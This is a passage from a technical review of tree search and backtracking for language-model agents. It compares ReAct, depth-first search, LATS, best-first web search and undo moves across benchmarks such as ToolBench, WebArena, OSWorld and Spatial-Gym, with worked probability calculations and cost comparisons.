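If success rates across problems follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the average success rate is α/(α + β), and the correlation between two runs on the same problem is 1/(α + β + 1). The median correlation in the data was 0.74. With an average success rate of 0.36, this gives α ≈ 0.12 and β ≈ 0.22. The chance of at least one success in five runs is then just under 0.5, compared with 0.89 if the runs were independent. An agent that repaired about 30% of its failures would do as well in one run.

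That correlation may be too high for agents. The models wrote each program in one go, without tools, and the study used a low sampling temperature, which makes repeated outputs more alike. Long agent runs probably differ more. But the calculation still assumes a perfect judge.

### How backtracking can go wrong

Returning to the middle of a run should take fewer attempts than restarting, but the search has to decide where to return to, and depth-first search often decides badly. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, call this the initial-commitment problem. Here is a version of their example, with the goal two steps from the root:

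```
start
├─ 0.51 ─ left ── splits 0.5 / 0.5 at every step, no goal anywhere
└─ 0.49 ─ right ─ 1.0 ─ goal
```

The model scores the left branch only slightly higher than the right, but depth-first search still explores all of the left branch first. If the left subtree has ten levels, the search visits 1,023 states before it tries the right branch.

If the search accepts the first finished answer, it does worse still. It returns a wrong answer from a leaf on the left without ever backtracking, as a ReAct agent does if it always takes its most probable step. A ReAct agent that samples its steps would take the right-hand branch 49% of the time, and at least one of five independent runs would reach the goal with probability 0.97. In this tree, restarting works much better than depth-first backtracking.

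Levin tree search chooses the next state by a cost that combines depth with the model's own probabilities:

cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

Here g(s) is the depth of state s, and π(s) is the product of the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. The search always expands the state with the lowest cost. The left branch costs 1/0.51 ≈ 1.96 and the right branch 1/0.49 ≈ 2.04, so it expands the left branch and then the right. The goal now costs 2/0.49 ≈ 4.08, while each state below the left branch costs 2/(0.51 × 0.5) ≈ 7.84, so the search expands the goal next.

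This method needs no separate scorer, and the number of states it expands before it reaches a finished answer is at most the lowest cost of any finished answer in the tree. This guarantee covers wrong answers as well as right ones. When a program samples only a few steps from each node, the guarantee covers only the answers in the sampled tree.

Levin tree search is much less effective when the model is confidently wrong. If the model gave the wrong first action a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01, the goal would have a cost of 200, and the search would expand 63 states on the left before reaching it. Search guided by the model's own probabilities should be good at correcting choices the model was unsure about and bad at correcting confident mistakes. An agent that acts on the world must also restore the environment whenever the search jumps between branches, and the method's cost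 doesn't include this. Pendurkar and Sharon tested the method on text puzzles, where it matched or beat depth-first search.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Most search methods for agents rely on a value function instead. Return to the search that checks each step at once and retries from the same node, but suppose that its check is correct only with probability a, for good and bad steps alike. The share of accepted steps that are right is

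(1 − e)a / ((1 − e)a + e(1 − a))

If each step is wrong with probability e = 0.05 and the check judges steps correctly with probability a = 0.9, an accepted step is correct with probability about 0.994, and a run of 20 steps succeeds with probability 0.89. Five independent runs with a perfect judge succeed equally often, but they take 100 attempted steps instead of about 23. Even with a = 0.8, the run succeeds 77% of the time. With a = 0.5, the check is no better than chance and does not improve the success rate.

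These numbers are so favourable because the calculation spreads the errors evenly over the steps. Real tasks probably have many easy steps and a few hard ones, and the hard ones need a much better scorer. An accepted step is more likely right than wrong only if the scorer's accuracy a is higher than the model's error rate e at that step. If the model gets a step wrong 90% of the time, only 31% of the steps that a scorer with 80% accuracy accepts are right. With 99% accuracy, the figure is 92%.

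The formula also assumes that the scorer's errors are unrelated to the agent's, but often the same model does both jobs. If it clicked on bottle A because it overlooked the capacity, it may overlook the capacity again when it rates the page.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate scoring must be for tree search to be useful in practice. They compared tree search with re-ranking, which samples several complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. The tasks were database queries and school mathematics problems, with programs as answers. To control scoring accuracy, they built an artificial scorer that had access to the correct answer and inverted its score at random at a chosen rate.

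Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer's accuracy was 80% or lower, and began to do better at about 90%. This is a stricter test than the formula above because re-ranking also benefits from the scorer, so search has to be a better use of the scorer than choosing among finished answers. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to tree search continuing from a wrong partial program that had received a high score and hardly exploring anything else. Their tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

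The threshold of 90% is specific to these tasks and this search algorithm, and the language models used as scorers are now old. A more lasting result is that a scorer's accuracy depends on the information it is given. When GPT-3.5 was told whether a program ran and what it returned, its accuracy on one set of database queries rose from 67% to 90%. Agents have an advantage over pure reasoning because they get such evidence after every action. In LATS, Zhou and colleagues already use this evidence by having the model rate a step only after the observation comes back.

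A later theoretical study suggests that backtracking can also compensate for a poor scorer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that small scoring errors can compound when a program only adds to a text. In one example, the score lags one step behind. It can't help choose the next step but can show that the previous one was bad, so only a program that can backtrack can use it.

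Their algorithm, VGB, moves through the tree at random, either adding a step to the current partial text or removing the last one. Removal becomes more likely when the possible next steps look worse than the current score implied. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB produces finished answers with almost exactly the right probabilities, however long the text is, if the score of every partial text is within a fixed factor of its true value and the scores of finished answers are exact. The result doesn't cover a scorer that confidently rejects the right path, because giving zero to a promising partial text breaks the first condition.

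The number of moves needed for the guarantee also grows roughly with the cube of the run's length, so a run of 20 steps takes thousands of moves. This is practical when a move only adds or deletes text, but a web agent would have to restore the site each time it stepped back.

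## Experiments that add search to the same model

Adding a search program to a ReAct agent gives it more attempts, a way to choose among them, and the ability to return to the middle of a run. If search beats a single ReAct run, any of these changes could be the reason. The most informative experiments therefore include a control that uses a similar amount of computation for best-of-k sampling with ReAct, which provides the extra attempts and the choice among them but can't backtrack.

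### Returning when the model gives up

*ToolLLM* traces the failures of ReAct agents to two causes. One is error propagation, in which a mistaken action traps the model in a loop of calling a service the wrong way or inventing services that don't exist. The other is limited exploration, in which the agent tries only one direction, and even GPT-4 often failed to find a working path.

The project's depth-first search has no separate scorer. It backtracks only when the model calls "Finish by Giving Up", so the model has to detect that it is stuck.

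The test instructions came from ToolBench, the project's collection of tasks for over 16,000 real web services, such as weather, sports and finance data. Some tasks need one tool, and others need several from the same category or themed collection. An evaluator built on ChatGPT determined whether each run had completed its instruction, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 87.1% of the time. The table gives the percentage of instructions that ChatGPT completed with each method.

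| Method | One tool | Several tools, same category | Several tools, same collection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 37.8 | 40.6 | 27.6 | 35.3 |
| Repeated ReAct at the cost of the search | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.6 | 44.5 |
| Depth-first search | 58.0 | 70.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 |

Repeated ReAct passed if any of its runs found a valid solution, which is equivalent to always selecting a correct run when there was one. More attempts and perfect selection together account for about 9 of the 28.5 points that search gained. The other 19 come from resuming at an earlier node with the failed attempts still in the prompt. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of going back from the benefit of having the failed attempts in the prompt.

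Repetition helped least on the hardest group, where it added 7 points and search added 35. This would be expected if the repeated runs failed for shared reasons. If the search used two and a half times as much compute as one ReAct run, independent retries with the same compute would have raised the success rate from 35.3% to about 66%, roughly the level search reached. The actual retries reached 44.5%.

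That cost figure comes from a later test. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, ran ReAct and the same depth-first search on two sets of 200 ToolBench tasks. They counted a task as solved only if the agent used all the required tools, which human experts had picked out. With GPT-3.5, search raised success from 54.0% to 69.5% on one set and from 55.0% to 67.5% on the other. With a DeepSeek model it raised success from 40% to 55% and from 41% to 54%. It used between 2.5 and 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write. (The paper's text gives an average improvement of 30.76 points, but the gains in its own table are 12.5 to 15.5 points, so the larger number appears to be a relative gain.)

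Huang and colleagues did not run a control that used equal computation, but they varied how many steps a single ReAct run could take. With GPT-3.5, success on the first set rose from 32.5% with six steps to 49.5% with ten, then levelled off at 51.5% to 54% with twelve and fourteen. So a slightly longer run probably would not have closed the gap.

Search also raised the share of calls in which the DeepSeek model named a tool that didn't exist, from under 1% to between 17% and 19%. Repeatedly prompting a model for a different action can apparently lead it to invent one.

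The gain from search also differed between models in 2023. In a larger set of tests, *ToolLLM* reports that search raised ChatGPT's score from 40.2% to 64.8% and GPT-4's from 57.2% to 71.1%. The largest gain, from 29.0% to 66.7%, was for a small open model that the project had trained on paths found by the same search.

### LATS on questions, programs and shopping

LATS replaces the model's decision to give up with numerical scores. Zhou and colleagues describe one round of it as six operations:

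1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing the most promising child at each level, until it reaches a leaf.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several next steps from the leaf, usually five. The program executes each and stores the result as a new child.
3. **Evaluation.** The program scores every new child.
4. **Simulation.** The program continues from the highest-scoring child, expanding and scoring as it goes, until the run ends.
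5. **Backpropagation.** The program updates the average score of every node on the path with the outcome.
6. **Reflection.** If the run failed, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program adds it to later prompts.

The rounds continue until a run succeeds or the budget of runs is spent. In the selection step, "most promising" means the highest value of a formula called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees":

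UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the value of child s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent p, and w is the exploration weight. The second term is large for children with few visits, so the search sometimes returns to options it has rarely tried.

Suppose w = 1 and a node has two children. Child A has an average value of 0.6 after six visits, and child B has 0.4 after one. With seven visits to the parent, A scores 0.6 + √(1.95/6) ≈ 1.17 and B scores 0.4 + √1.95 ≈ 1.79, so the search picks B. If B's average stays at 0.4, the search picks B three times in a row before returning to A.

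A new child has no outcomes yet, so its starting value comes from the model:

V(s) = λ × LM(s) + (1 − λ) × SC(s)

LM(s) is the model's rating of the path so far. SC(s), the self-consistency score, is higher when several samples from the same node proposed the same action. λ sets the balance between the two scores.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, allowing it up to 50 runs per question. The table lists the methods that used Wikipedia, including versions of LATS with one part removed or changed.

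| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 50 runs | 38% |
| ReAct, best of 250 runs | 42% |
| LATS without the model's ratings | 37% |
| LATS with plain depth-first search | 42% |
| LATS with one next step per node | 48% |
| LATS without reflections | 58% |
| Full LATS | 63% |

Best-of-k sampling tests the formula for independent runs exactly, because the environment revealed whether each answer was right and a question counts as solved if any run solves it. With a single-run success rate of 0.32, fifty independent runs would solve practically every question, but the real runs solved 38%. The formula for success rates that follow a beta distribution matches this figure if the correlation between two runs on the same question is about 0.94. With that correlation, it gives 40% for 250 runs, close to the measured 42%. GPT-3.5 either could answer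 a question with this prompt and search tool or almost never could, so repeated runs solved few additional questions.

According to *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), tree search can use its samples better than repeated runs do, but only when the signal at each step is informative. Results from altered versions of LATS are consistent with this. Without the model's ratings, LATS could still backtrack but scored 37%, no better than repeated ReAct. It scored 42% with the ratings and plain depth-first search, which drops low-rated branches and never uses the averages from earlier outcomes. With 100 questions, that version's four-point lead over the best of 50 ReAct runs is within chance, but its 21-point gap below the full method is not. Best-of-250 sampling, which uses about as many sampled steps as 50 LATS runs with five candidates each, also falls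 21 points short of the full method. Reflections account for about five points of the full score, and most of the rest depends on combining scores with the freedom to resume anywhere in the tree.

Depth-first search therefore did well on ToolBench and badly here, probably because the two tasks give the model different feedback. A failed call to a web service often returns an error message, which gives the model a reason to give up at the right moment. But a wrong search in a chain of Wikipedia searches usually returns an ordinary page, so the model gets no sign of failure until after it answers.

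Users normally can't give the program feedback on its answers. Without that feedback, the program would have to pick an answer by its own scores, and the result would be lower than 63%. The comparison between ReAct and LATS is still fair because both received the same feedback.

Zhou and colleagues report inconsistent results for one baseline, a version of Tree of Thoughts they built to search over ReAct steps. For 50 runs, two of their tables give it 39% and two others give it 49%. One of the tables also lists 39% for 30 runs, so the lower figure may belong to the smaller number of runs. A score of 39% would match repeated ReAct, so this search is clearly better only if 49% is correct.

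The gains varied on other tasks. On WebShop, a single ReAct run bought a fully matching product for 28% of 50 requests, the best of 30 ReAct runs did so for 32%, and LATS did so for 38%, which is three more purchases than the best of 30. The average share of requested features that the product matched rose more, from 59.1% for the best of 30 to 75.9% for LATS.

For programming, each step in LATS is a complete program, scored by the share of model-written tests it passes. There is nothing to undo, so the search's advantage comes from trying many programs and using the test results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, LATS with GPT-3.5 solved 83.8%, compared with 56.9% for ReAct and 68.1% for Reflexion. With GPT-4, Reflexion already solved 91.0%, which left little room for improvement, and LATS solved 92.7%, about three more problems.

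### Best-first search on websites

Koh and colleagues tested search on two benchmarks of everyday web tasks, in which the agent clicks and types on working websites modeled on real ones. WebArena has 812 tasks on five sites, including a shop, a forum and a map. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also require the agent to understand images.

At each step, their program samples 20 proposals for the next action and keeps the five most frequent. To score a page, it prompts GPT-4o with the task and the screenshots so far for one of three verdicts: success (worth 1), failure but on the right track (0.5), or failure (0). The score is the average of 20 verdicts. The program searches up to five actions ahead, using reset and replay to return to earlier pages. It evaluates at most 20 pages and then goes to the one with the highest score.

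Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Llama-3-70B, a weaker open model, improved from 7.6% to 16.7% on VisualWebArena and from 7.6% to 10.1% on WebArena. These agents could take only five actions in total. Longer runs alone would not have helped much, since a GPT-4o agent without search scored 19.8% on VisualWebArena when it could take 30 actions.

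In one shopping task, for example, the agent had to add two types of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first item, went back to the homepage and never reached the second. With search, the same model tried other continuations, abandoned the unsuccessful ones, typed a new query and found the second item.

To find out where the gain came from, Koh and colleagues ran further tests on 200 VisualWebArena tasks.

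| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Re-ranking of whole runs | Levels off near 30% |
| Search one step ahead, five branches | 32.0% |
| Search two steps ahead, five branches | 35.0% |
| Search five steps ahead, five branches | 37.0% |
| The same search with a perfect success signal | 43.5% |

Re-ranking, which used the same scorer as the search, levelled off after about seven runs. Seven independent runs with a perfect judge would have solved 86% of the tasks, so either the runs tended to fail on the same tasks or the scorer chose badly. The test can't distinguish these explanations. With roughly equal computation (five runs or five examined pages), search solved 32.0% of the tasks, only about four tasks more than re-ranking solved at its plateau. The advantage was larger with more computation, because search kept improving up to 20 pages.

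Looking one step ahead produced 7.5 of the 12.5 points that the full search added. The program tried five actions, compared the resulting pages and returned to the best one. This is the smallest form of backtracking, and its main benefit is that the program compares real results instead of predicted ones. Reducing the branching factor from five to three lowered the success rate at this depth to 26.0%, which almost erased the gain.

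The quality of the scorer mattered as much as the shape of the tree. When the scorer gave one verdict per page instead of an average of 20, the full search solved only 28.5% of tasks, less than re-ranking with the better scorer. With an open vision model as the scorer, it solved 30.0%. With a perfect success signal, it solved 43.5%, so scoring with GPT-4o achieved about two thirds of the gain available from this tree. In the 56.5% of tasks that still failed, the model may not have proposed the right action, the task may have needed more than five actions, or the search may have run out of pages first.

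Search also raised WebArena scores less than better agent design did. Koh and colleagues list several published agents that follow a single path and score far above their search agent's 19.2%. AgentOccam, which changed what the agent reads and which actions it can take, reached 43.1%. These design changes could in principle be combined with search, but the comparison suggests that following a single path was not the main limit on this benchmark in 2024.

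### Search when actions have real effects

Koh and colleagues use "destructive" for actions that are irreversible or hard to undo, such as placing an order. Their algorithm executes every candidate action without checking whether it is destructive. They suggest using a classifier or rules that put certain pages off limits, and they argue that such filters are easier to add to search than to re-ranking.

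The search in *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) tries safe actions first and postpones destructive ones. Before a click, the program guesses from the button's type and label whether the action is destructive. Links and buttons labelled "back" or "search" count as safe, while other buttons count as potentially destructive. After the click, the program checks the browser's network traffic. A request that only fetches data suggests the action was harmless, while one that sends, changes or deletes data suggests it was destructive.

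After a destructive action, the program discards all earlier nodes and makes the current page the new root. In the water-bottle shop, it would probably open both bottles' pages before clicking Buy Now. After the purchase, its frontier would hold a single node, so, like a ReAct agent, it would have no earlier node to return to.

Dihan and colleagues also replaced the slow method of returning to earlier pages. Their program jumps to the nearest saved web address and repeats only the last few steps, such as scrolling or filling in a form, instead of resetting the site and replaying everything. It does this in a second browser tab and compares each page with a stored copy. If a page has changed, it abandons the attempt and leaves the main tab as it was. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) similarly replays from the nearest address.

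Their system solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, almost three times the 19.2% that Koh and colleagues reached with search and an earlier agent design. Search doesn't account for all of the gain, because the system also removes invalid actions before trying them, varies the prompt to get more diverse proposals, and merges duplicates. A single-path agent could also use at least the first of these. Still, the result shows that a search agent can score well on the web without assuming that it can undo everything.

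### Tests with newer models

The advantage of search has become less reliable in tests from 2025 and 2026. It held in one comparison of LATS with ReAct, shrank for depth-first search, and reversed on a set of long data-science tasks.

The favourable comparison comes from Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), whose method, *ToolGate*, checks each tool call against formal conditions. They ran ReAct, depth-first search and LATS as baselines on ToolBench with four newer models. The table shows average pass rates over the three groups of instructions.

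| Model | ReAct | Depth-first search | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 50.0% | 55.8% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 57.3% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.8% | 66.9% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 84.6% |

The gain from depth-first search has fallen since 2023. It was 24.6 points with ChatGPT and 13.9 with GPT-4 in the larger *ToolLLM* test, and 7.4 with GPT-5.2. Newer models fail less often, which explains part of the drop, but the search also repaired a smaller share of failures: 41% with ChatGPT, 32% with GPT-4 and 20% with GPT-5.2. The trend is only approximate because the tests ran years apart, with different judges and probably different versions of the web services.

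LATS kept an advantage of over 20 points with every model. The comparison did not include repeated ReAct runs with the same amount of compute, so the gain could come from extra attempts as well as from backtracking. On a second benchmark, MCP-Universe, LATS with GPT-5.2 solved 36.36% of the tasks on managing code repositories and ReAct solved 24.24%. All the scores for this group are multiples of about 3%, which suggests that it has 33 tasks and that LATS solved four more than ReAct.

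*ToolGate* provides better evidence on what search needs. Before a call, the program tests whether the required information is available and verified. After the call, it tests whether the result has the right form and meaning, and discards it if not. With GPT-5.2, ReAct averaged 36.0% on MCP-Universe and depth-first search 38.3%. *ToolGate* scored 37.6% without its checks and 57.0% with them. Removing only the checks on results lowered the score by 10.8 points, and removing only the checks before a call lowered it by 4.5. So almost the whole gain over ReAct came from better information about which steps were bad. Liu and colleagues designed *ToolGate*, so the size of its lead deserves some caution, but the comparison with and without the checks uses the same system.

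*ML-Tool-Bench* is a harder test because the agent must call 20 or more tools in a row. Its tasks are 15 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build prediction models. The agent has 61 tools for loading data, cleaning it and training models. The benchmark measures the share of ten runs that produce a valid result, and the percentile the result would have earned on the public leaderboard (higher is better).

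With GPT-4o, the median task had 60% valid runs under both ReAct and LATS, and a leaderboard percentile of 0.6 under ReAct and 7.2 under LATS. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, ReAct produced valid results in 30% of runs and LATS in 20%, and both had a median percentile of 0. The model that scored the nodes gave inconsistent ratings as the histories grew longer. In one LATS run, one branch had already trained a model, but failed branches received higher ratings, and the run ended without a valid result.

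Two other versions of Monte Carlo tree search did much better. One replaced the model's ratings with fixed rewards for completed stages, such as loading the data or removing missing values. The other divided the task into subtasks and offered only the tools relevant to each. With GPT-4.1-mini, the two versions produced valid results in 70% and 80% of runs, with median percentiles of 14.4 and 16.3, respectively.

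Search alone can't explain these gains either. The two versions also received written explanations when a stage failed, which ReAct and LATS did not. When the second version had all 61 tools available at every stage, its rate of valid runs on five tasks fell from 80% to 30%, the same as ReAct's. A third version received the written explanations but no stage rewards, and scored a node only by whether it produced a model or a submission. With GPT-4.1-mini, 10% of its runs were valid.

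The strongest agent in the study was a ReAct agent without search that wrote a complete program, ran it, read the errors and revised it up to ten times. On six competitions with GPT-4.1-mini, 90% of its runs were valid, and its median percentile was 32.5. The two better search methods had 70% and 65% valid runs and percentiles of 18.3 and 20.8. The comparison isn't equal, because the code-writing agent could use anything in Python while the others had only the fixed tools, and the model may have seen Kaggle solutions in training. Still, the result fits the web experiments, where a better set of actions also helped more than search. Rewriting a program is also an easy way to correct mistakes, since the new version replaces the old one.

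Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, identify small budgets as another reason tree search can disappoint. With only tens or a few hundred evaluations, the exploration term in UCT dominates. In the example above, it sends the search to the worse child three times in a row. The standard algorithm also has to try all the children of a node before it goes deeper, even if the node is poor. Fang and Wang's version adds children only to nodes with good scores, and it estimates whether a new child is likely to be worth more than continuing with an existing one.

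Each node in their experiments is a complete solution, such as a program or a prompt, so the results are about choosing which solution to improve, not about recovering during a run. With Claude Sonnet 4 and 128 evaluations, their method solved 19.1% of hard programming problems, and standard Monte Carlo tree search solved 18.1%. In a second test, which involved designing a workflow for answering questions about texts, always improving the latest version scored 89.3, an existing search method 87.9, and their own 91.0. Scores typically varied by one to two points across three repetitions, so always improving the latest version was about as good as either search. Search helped much more on a chemistry task, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify molecules from laboratory measurements. It identified 79.8% with a single attempt at step-by-step reasoning, 89.8% with an existing tree search and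 91.0% with their method, although the single attempt used far less computing.

None of these tests includes the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest models tested are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and of these only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro appear in a direct comparison between ReAct and tree search over actions.

### The cost of search

The table shows the gains over a single ReAct run and what the studies report about cost. Gains are in percentage points of success rate, except for *ML-Tool-Bench*, where they refer to valid runs on five competitions.

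| Study and model | Gain from repeated runs | Gain from search | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolLLM*, ChatGPT | 9.2 | 28.5 | Same as the repeated runs |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek | Not tested | 12.5 to 15.5 | 2.5 to 2.9 times the tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 6 (50 runs), 10 (250 runs) | 31 | Up to 50 runs with five candidates per step |
| Koh and colleagues, GPT-4o | About 5.5 | 12.5 | Up to 20 times the model calls |
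| *ML-Tool-Bench*, LATS with GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | −10 | 10.6 times the price |
| *ML-Tool-Bench*, search by subtasks with GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | 50 | 3.2 times the price |

The two studies with missing controls don't show how much of the gain could come from spending the same money on more ReAct runs. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, 50 runs cost $7.08 with ReAct and $22.42 with the search by subtasks, so one search costs about as much as three ReAct runs. If a ReAct run is valid 30% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of three would be valid 66% of the time, compared with 80% for the search. Real runs are not independent, so the search's true advantage is probably larger than these 14 points, though part of it comes from the stage feedback and the restricted tools.

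Cost also limits what researchers test. The *ML-Tool-Bench* experiments left out frontier models to stay within a $5,000 budget, since GPT-5.2 costs 4.4 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini per input token and 8.8 times as much per output token. Resource use is also hard to compare across studies, because some count tokens and others count runs, model calls or dollars. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call for a standard way to report computing so that accuracy can be compared for the same amount of computing.

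A tree search can cost less than a single path when the path has a long history. In Fang and Wang's workflow test, their search cost $15.26, while always improving the latest version cost $36.70. The linear method reread its whole growing history at every step, whereas the search often continued from a shorter one. Token use also differs between tree searches. On HotpotQA, LATS used about 173,000 tokens on average per solved question, compared with 210,000 for a version of Tree of Thoughts.

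## Experiments that change one part of the loop

Other experiments change only one part of the agent's loop, which makes it easier to tell what caused a gain. Some add a way to undo a step, and others change what the model writes before it acts.

### An undo move in a grid puzzle

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 500 puzzles in the style of the video game *The Witness*. The player draws one continuous line along the edges of a grid, from a start point to an end point, following rules set by symbols on the grid. For example, the line may have to pass through every dot or separate red squares from blue ones. People solve 98% of these puzzles.

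In the test environment, Spatial-Gym, the model reads the board and a list of legal moves each turn, reasons in text and extends the line one step in the direction it picks. A run ends when the line reaches the end point, when no legal move is left, or after 100 steps. In another version, the model can also retrace its line one step per turn, which frees the points it leaves. This undo move restores the environment state exactly.

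The table shows accuracy, the share of puzzles in which the line reached the end point and obeyed every rule.

| Model | Accuracy without undo | Accuracy with undo | Average steps without undo | Average steps with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 16.0% | 10.2% | 14.7 | 20.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11.4% | 9.6% | 14.8 | 24.6 |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.0% | 11.2% | 18.1 | 33.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10.6% | 9.6% | 15.7 | 29.3 |
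| R1 Distill 32B | 5.2% | 6.8% | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 5.0% | 11.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 2.7% | 3.8% | 14.4 | 20.2 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12.8 | 45.4 |

The undo move helped every model reach the end point more often. The completion rate rose from 50% to 88% for R1 Distill, from 60% to 89% for Qwen 3 32B and from 85% to 94% for GPT-OSS. However, few of the extra lines were correct. R1 Distill finished about 190 more puzzles but solved only eight more.

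The four weakest models gained between 1.0 and 2.7 points. Apart from Magistral's, these gains are five to eight puzzles out of 500 and could be chance. GPT-OSS solved 29 fewer puzzles, which is probably too large a drop to be chance. The whole drop came from the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, where its total fell from 72 to 43. On the three harder levels, it solved eight puzzles in each version.

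GPT-OSS also used the undo move least. Its median run took about 1.2 steps for each step of the final line, while Magistral's took about 2.2. Since every undo cancels one forward move, roughly 8% of GPT-OSS's moves were undos, compared with 27% of Magistral's.

Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that strong models rarely undo because their training rewards confident answers and penalises self-correction, but they did not test this. It would explain why a model does not use the option to undo, but not why its accuracy falls when it has that option.

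Their other explanation has some support in the data. The models drew shorter lines when they had the undo move, but harder puzzles need longer ones. A simple program that always takes the shortest route to the end point, ignoring most of the rules, solves 6.4% of the puzzles. If undoing pushes models towards short routes, models that score below 6.4% should improve and models above it should get worse. Seven of the eight models fit this pattern; the exception, Nemotron, hardly changed.

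### Why an undo move does not produce search

An undo move provides only the means of going back. The agent still has to notice its mistake and then choose differently.

Mistakes are especially hard to notice in Spatial-Gym because the environment checks most of the rules only when the line reaches the end point. The run ends there, so the model can no longer undo anything. Only dead ends become obvious earlier, and escaping from them is what raises the completion rate. A model can find other mistakes only by checking the rules itself as it goes.

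The model may also have no reason to choose differently after an undo. At each turn it receives the instructions and the current board. In a run that Kaesberg and colleagues print in full, GPT-OSS spends part of its second turn trying to work out where the line started, so it apparently can't read its earlier thoughts. If so, Spatial-Gym is not strictly a ReAct loop, because the context doesn't grow. An undo would also leave no record of the failed branch, so the model would probably make the same choice again. About 4% of runs reached the 100-step limit, mostly in unproductive loops of undoing.

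The more successful depth-first search in *ToolLLM* gave the model a record of its failed attempts and, often, an error message.

Training can also teach a model when to backtrack. *Step Back to Leap Forward* reports that this training improved results on the number puzzle Countdown by 40% over training on optimal solutions alone.

### Backtracking for a computer-use agent

*BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng et al., 2026) added both a way to judge when to go back and a record of failed paths. The agent operates a desktop computer from screenshots, using only the mouse and keyboard. It was tested on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real operating systems, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

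GPT-4o first writes a plan as a list of subtasks. A smaller model trained to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, carries them out. After each action a tracker, which also runs on GPT-4o, updates the list and chooses whether to continue, go back, give up or declare the task done. If it chooses to go back, the smaller model uses the record of its actions to work out which clicks or keystrokes will return it to an earlier screen. The tracker then checks whether the return worked. If it did, the program stores the failed path, and GPT-4o writes a new plan that avoids it.

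Lu and colleagues designed the agent to go back several steps at a time because they observed that the step just before an agent notices an error is often not the one that caused it. Checking each action as it happens would miss many of these errors.

The complete agent solved 28.2% of the 369 tasks, and the version without backtracking solved 26.3%. That difference of seven tasks could easily be due to chance, since each version was run only once. Without the tracker, which also triggers backtracking, the agent solved 23.6%, about the same as the 24.0% that UI-TARS scored by itself. So keeping the plan up to date may have helped at least as much as backtracking.

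The agent tried backtracking in 35.8% of the tasks, or about 132. It got back to a valid state in 65.5% of its attempts, and an attempt took 2.72 steps on average. The agent returned successfully in dozens of tasks, but the net gain was only seven solved tasks, which shows that an agent can often go back without recovering. About a third of the attempts failed to return, which is a weakness of going back through ordinary actions instead of restoring a saved copy of the machine. In the Chrome browser, where a click often changes the whole page, the agent got back more than 80% of the time.

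### Backtracking written out as text

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared written-out backtracking with best-of-k sampling, with the same amount of computation for each. The tasks were puzzles that need only reasoning, so there was no environment to restore.

They trained small models from scratch on two games. In Countdown, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, which takes three steps. The Sudoku puzzles were hard ones, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in at the start. For each game, one model learned from transcripts of a depth-first search, including the wrong turns and the returns. Another learned only from correct solutions. In the test, the backtracking model wrote one long text, and the direct model sampled many short answers and succeeded if any of them was right. (This is a fair way to score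 these games, because a program can easily check an answer.)

Even the backtracking model only adds text, so it never goes back in the history tree.

On Sudoku, the backtracking model did better at every budget. On Countdown, the direct model did. Qin and colleagues found two reasons for the poor result on Countdown:

- **The model copied the search it was trained on, including its faults.** The depth-first program solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and the model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the program did. The direct model solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts. Larger direct models also did better, but larger backtracking models did not.
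- **The model wrote out steps that it could have done without writing.** When Qin and colleagues removed one step of each search path from the training transcripts, the new model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original. This brought it about level with the direct model.

Long texts are also expensive. A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so this part of the work grows with the square of the length:

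comparisons for T tokens = T(T + 1) / 2

One text of 4,000 tokens needs about 8 million comparisons between tokens, while ten texts of 400 tokens need about 0.8 million in total. Similarly, an agent that keeps every failed attempt in its context needs more comparisons than one that processes each attempt separately, although reusing earlier computation avoids repeating the old comparisons.

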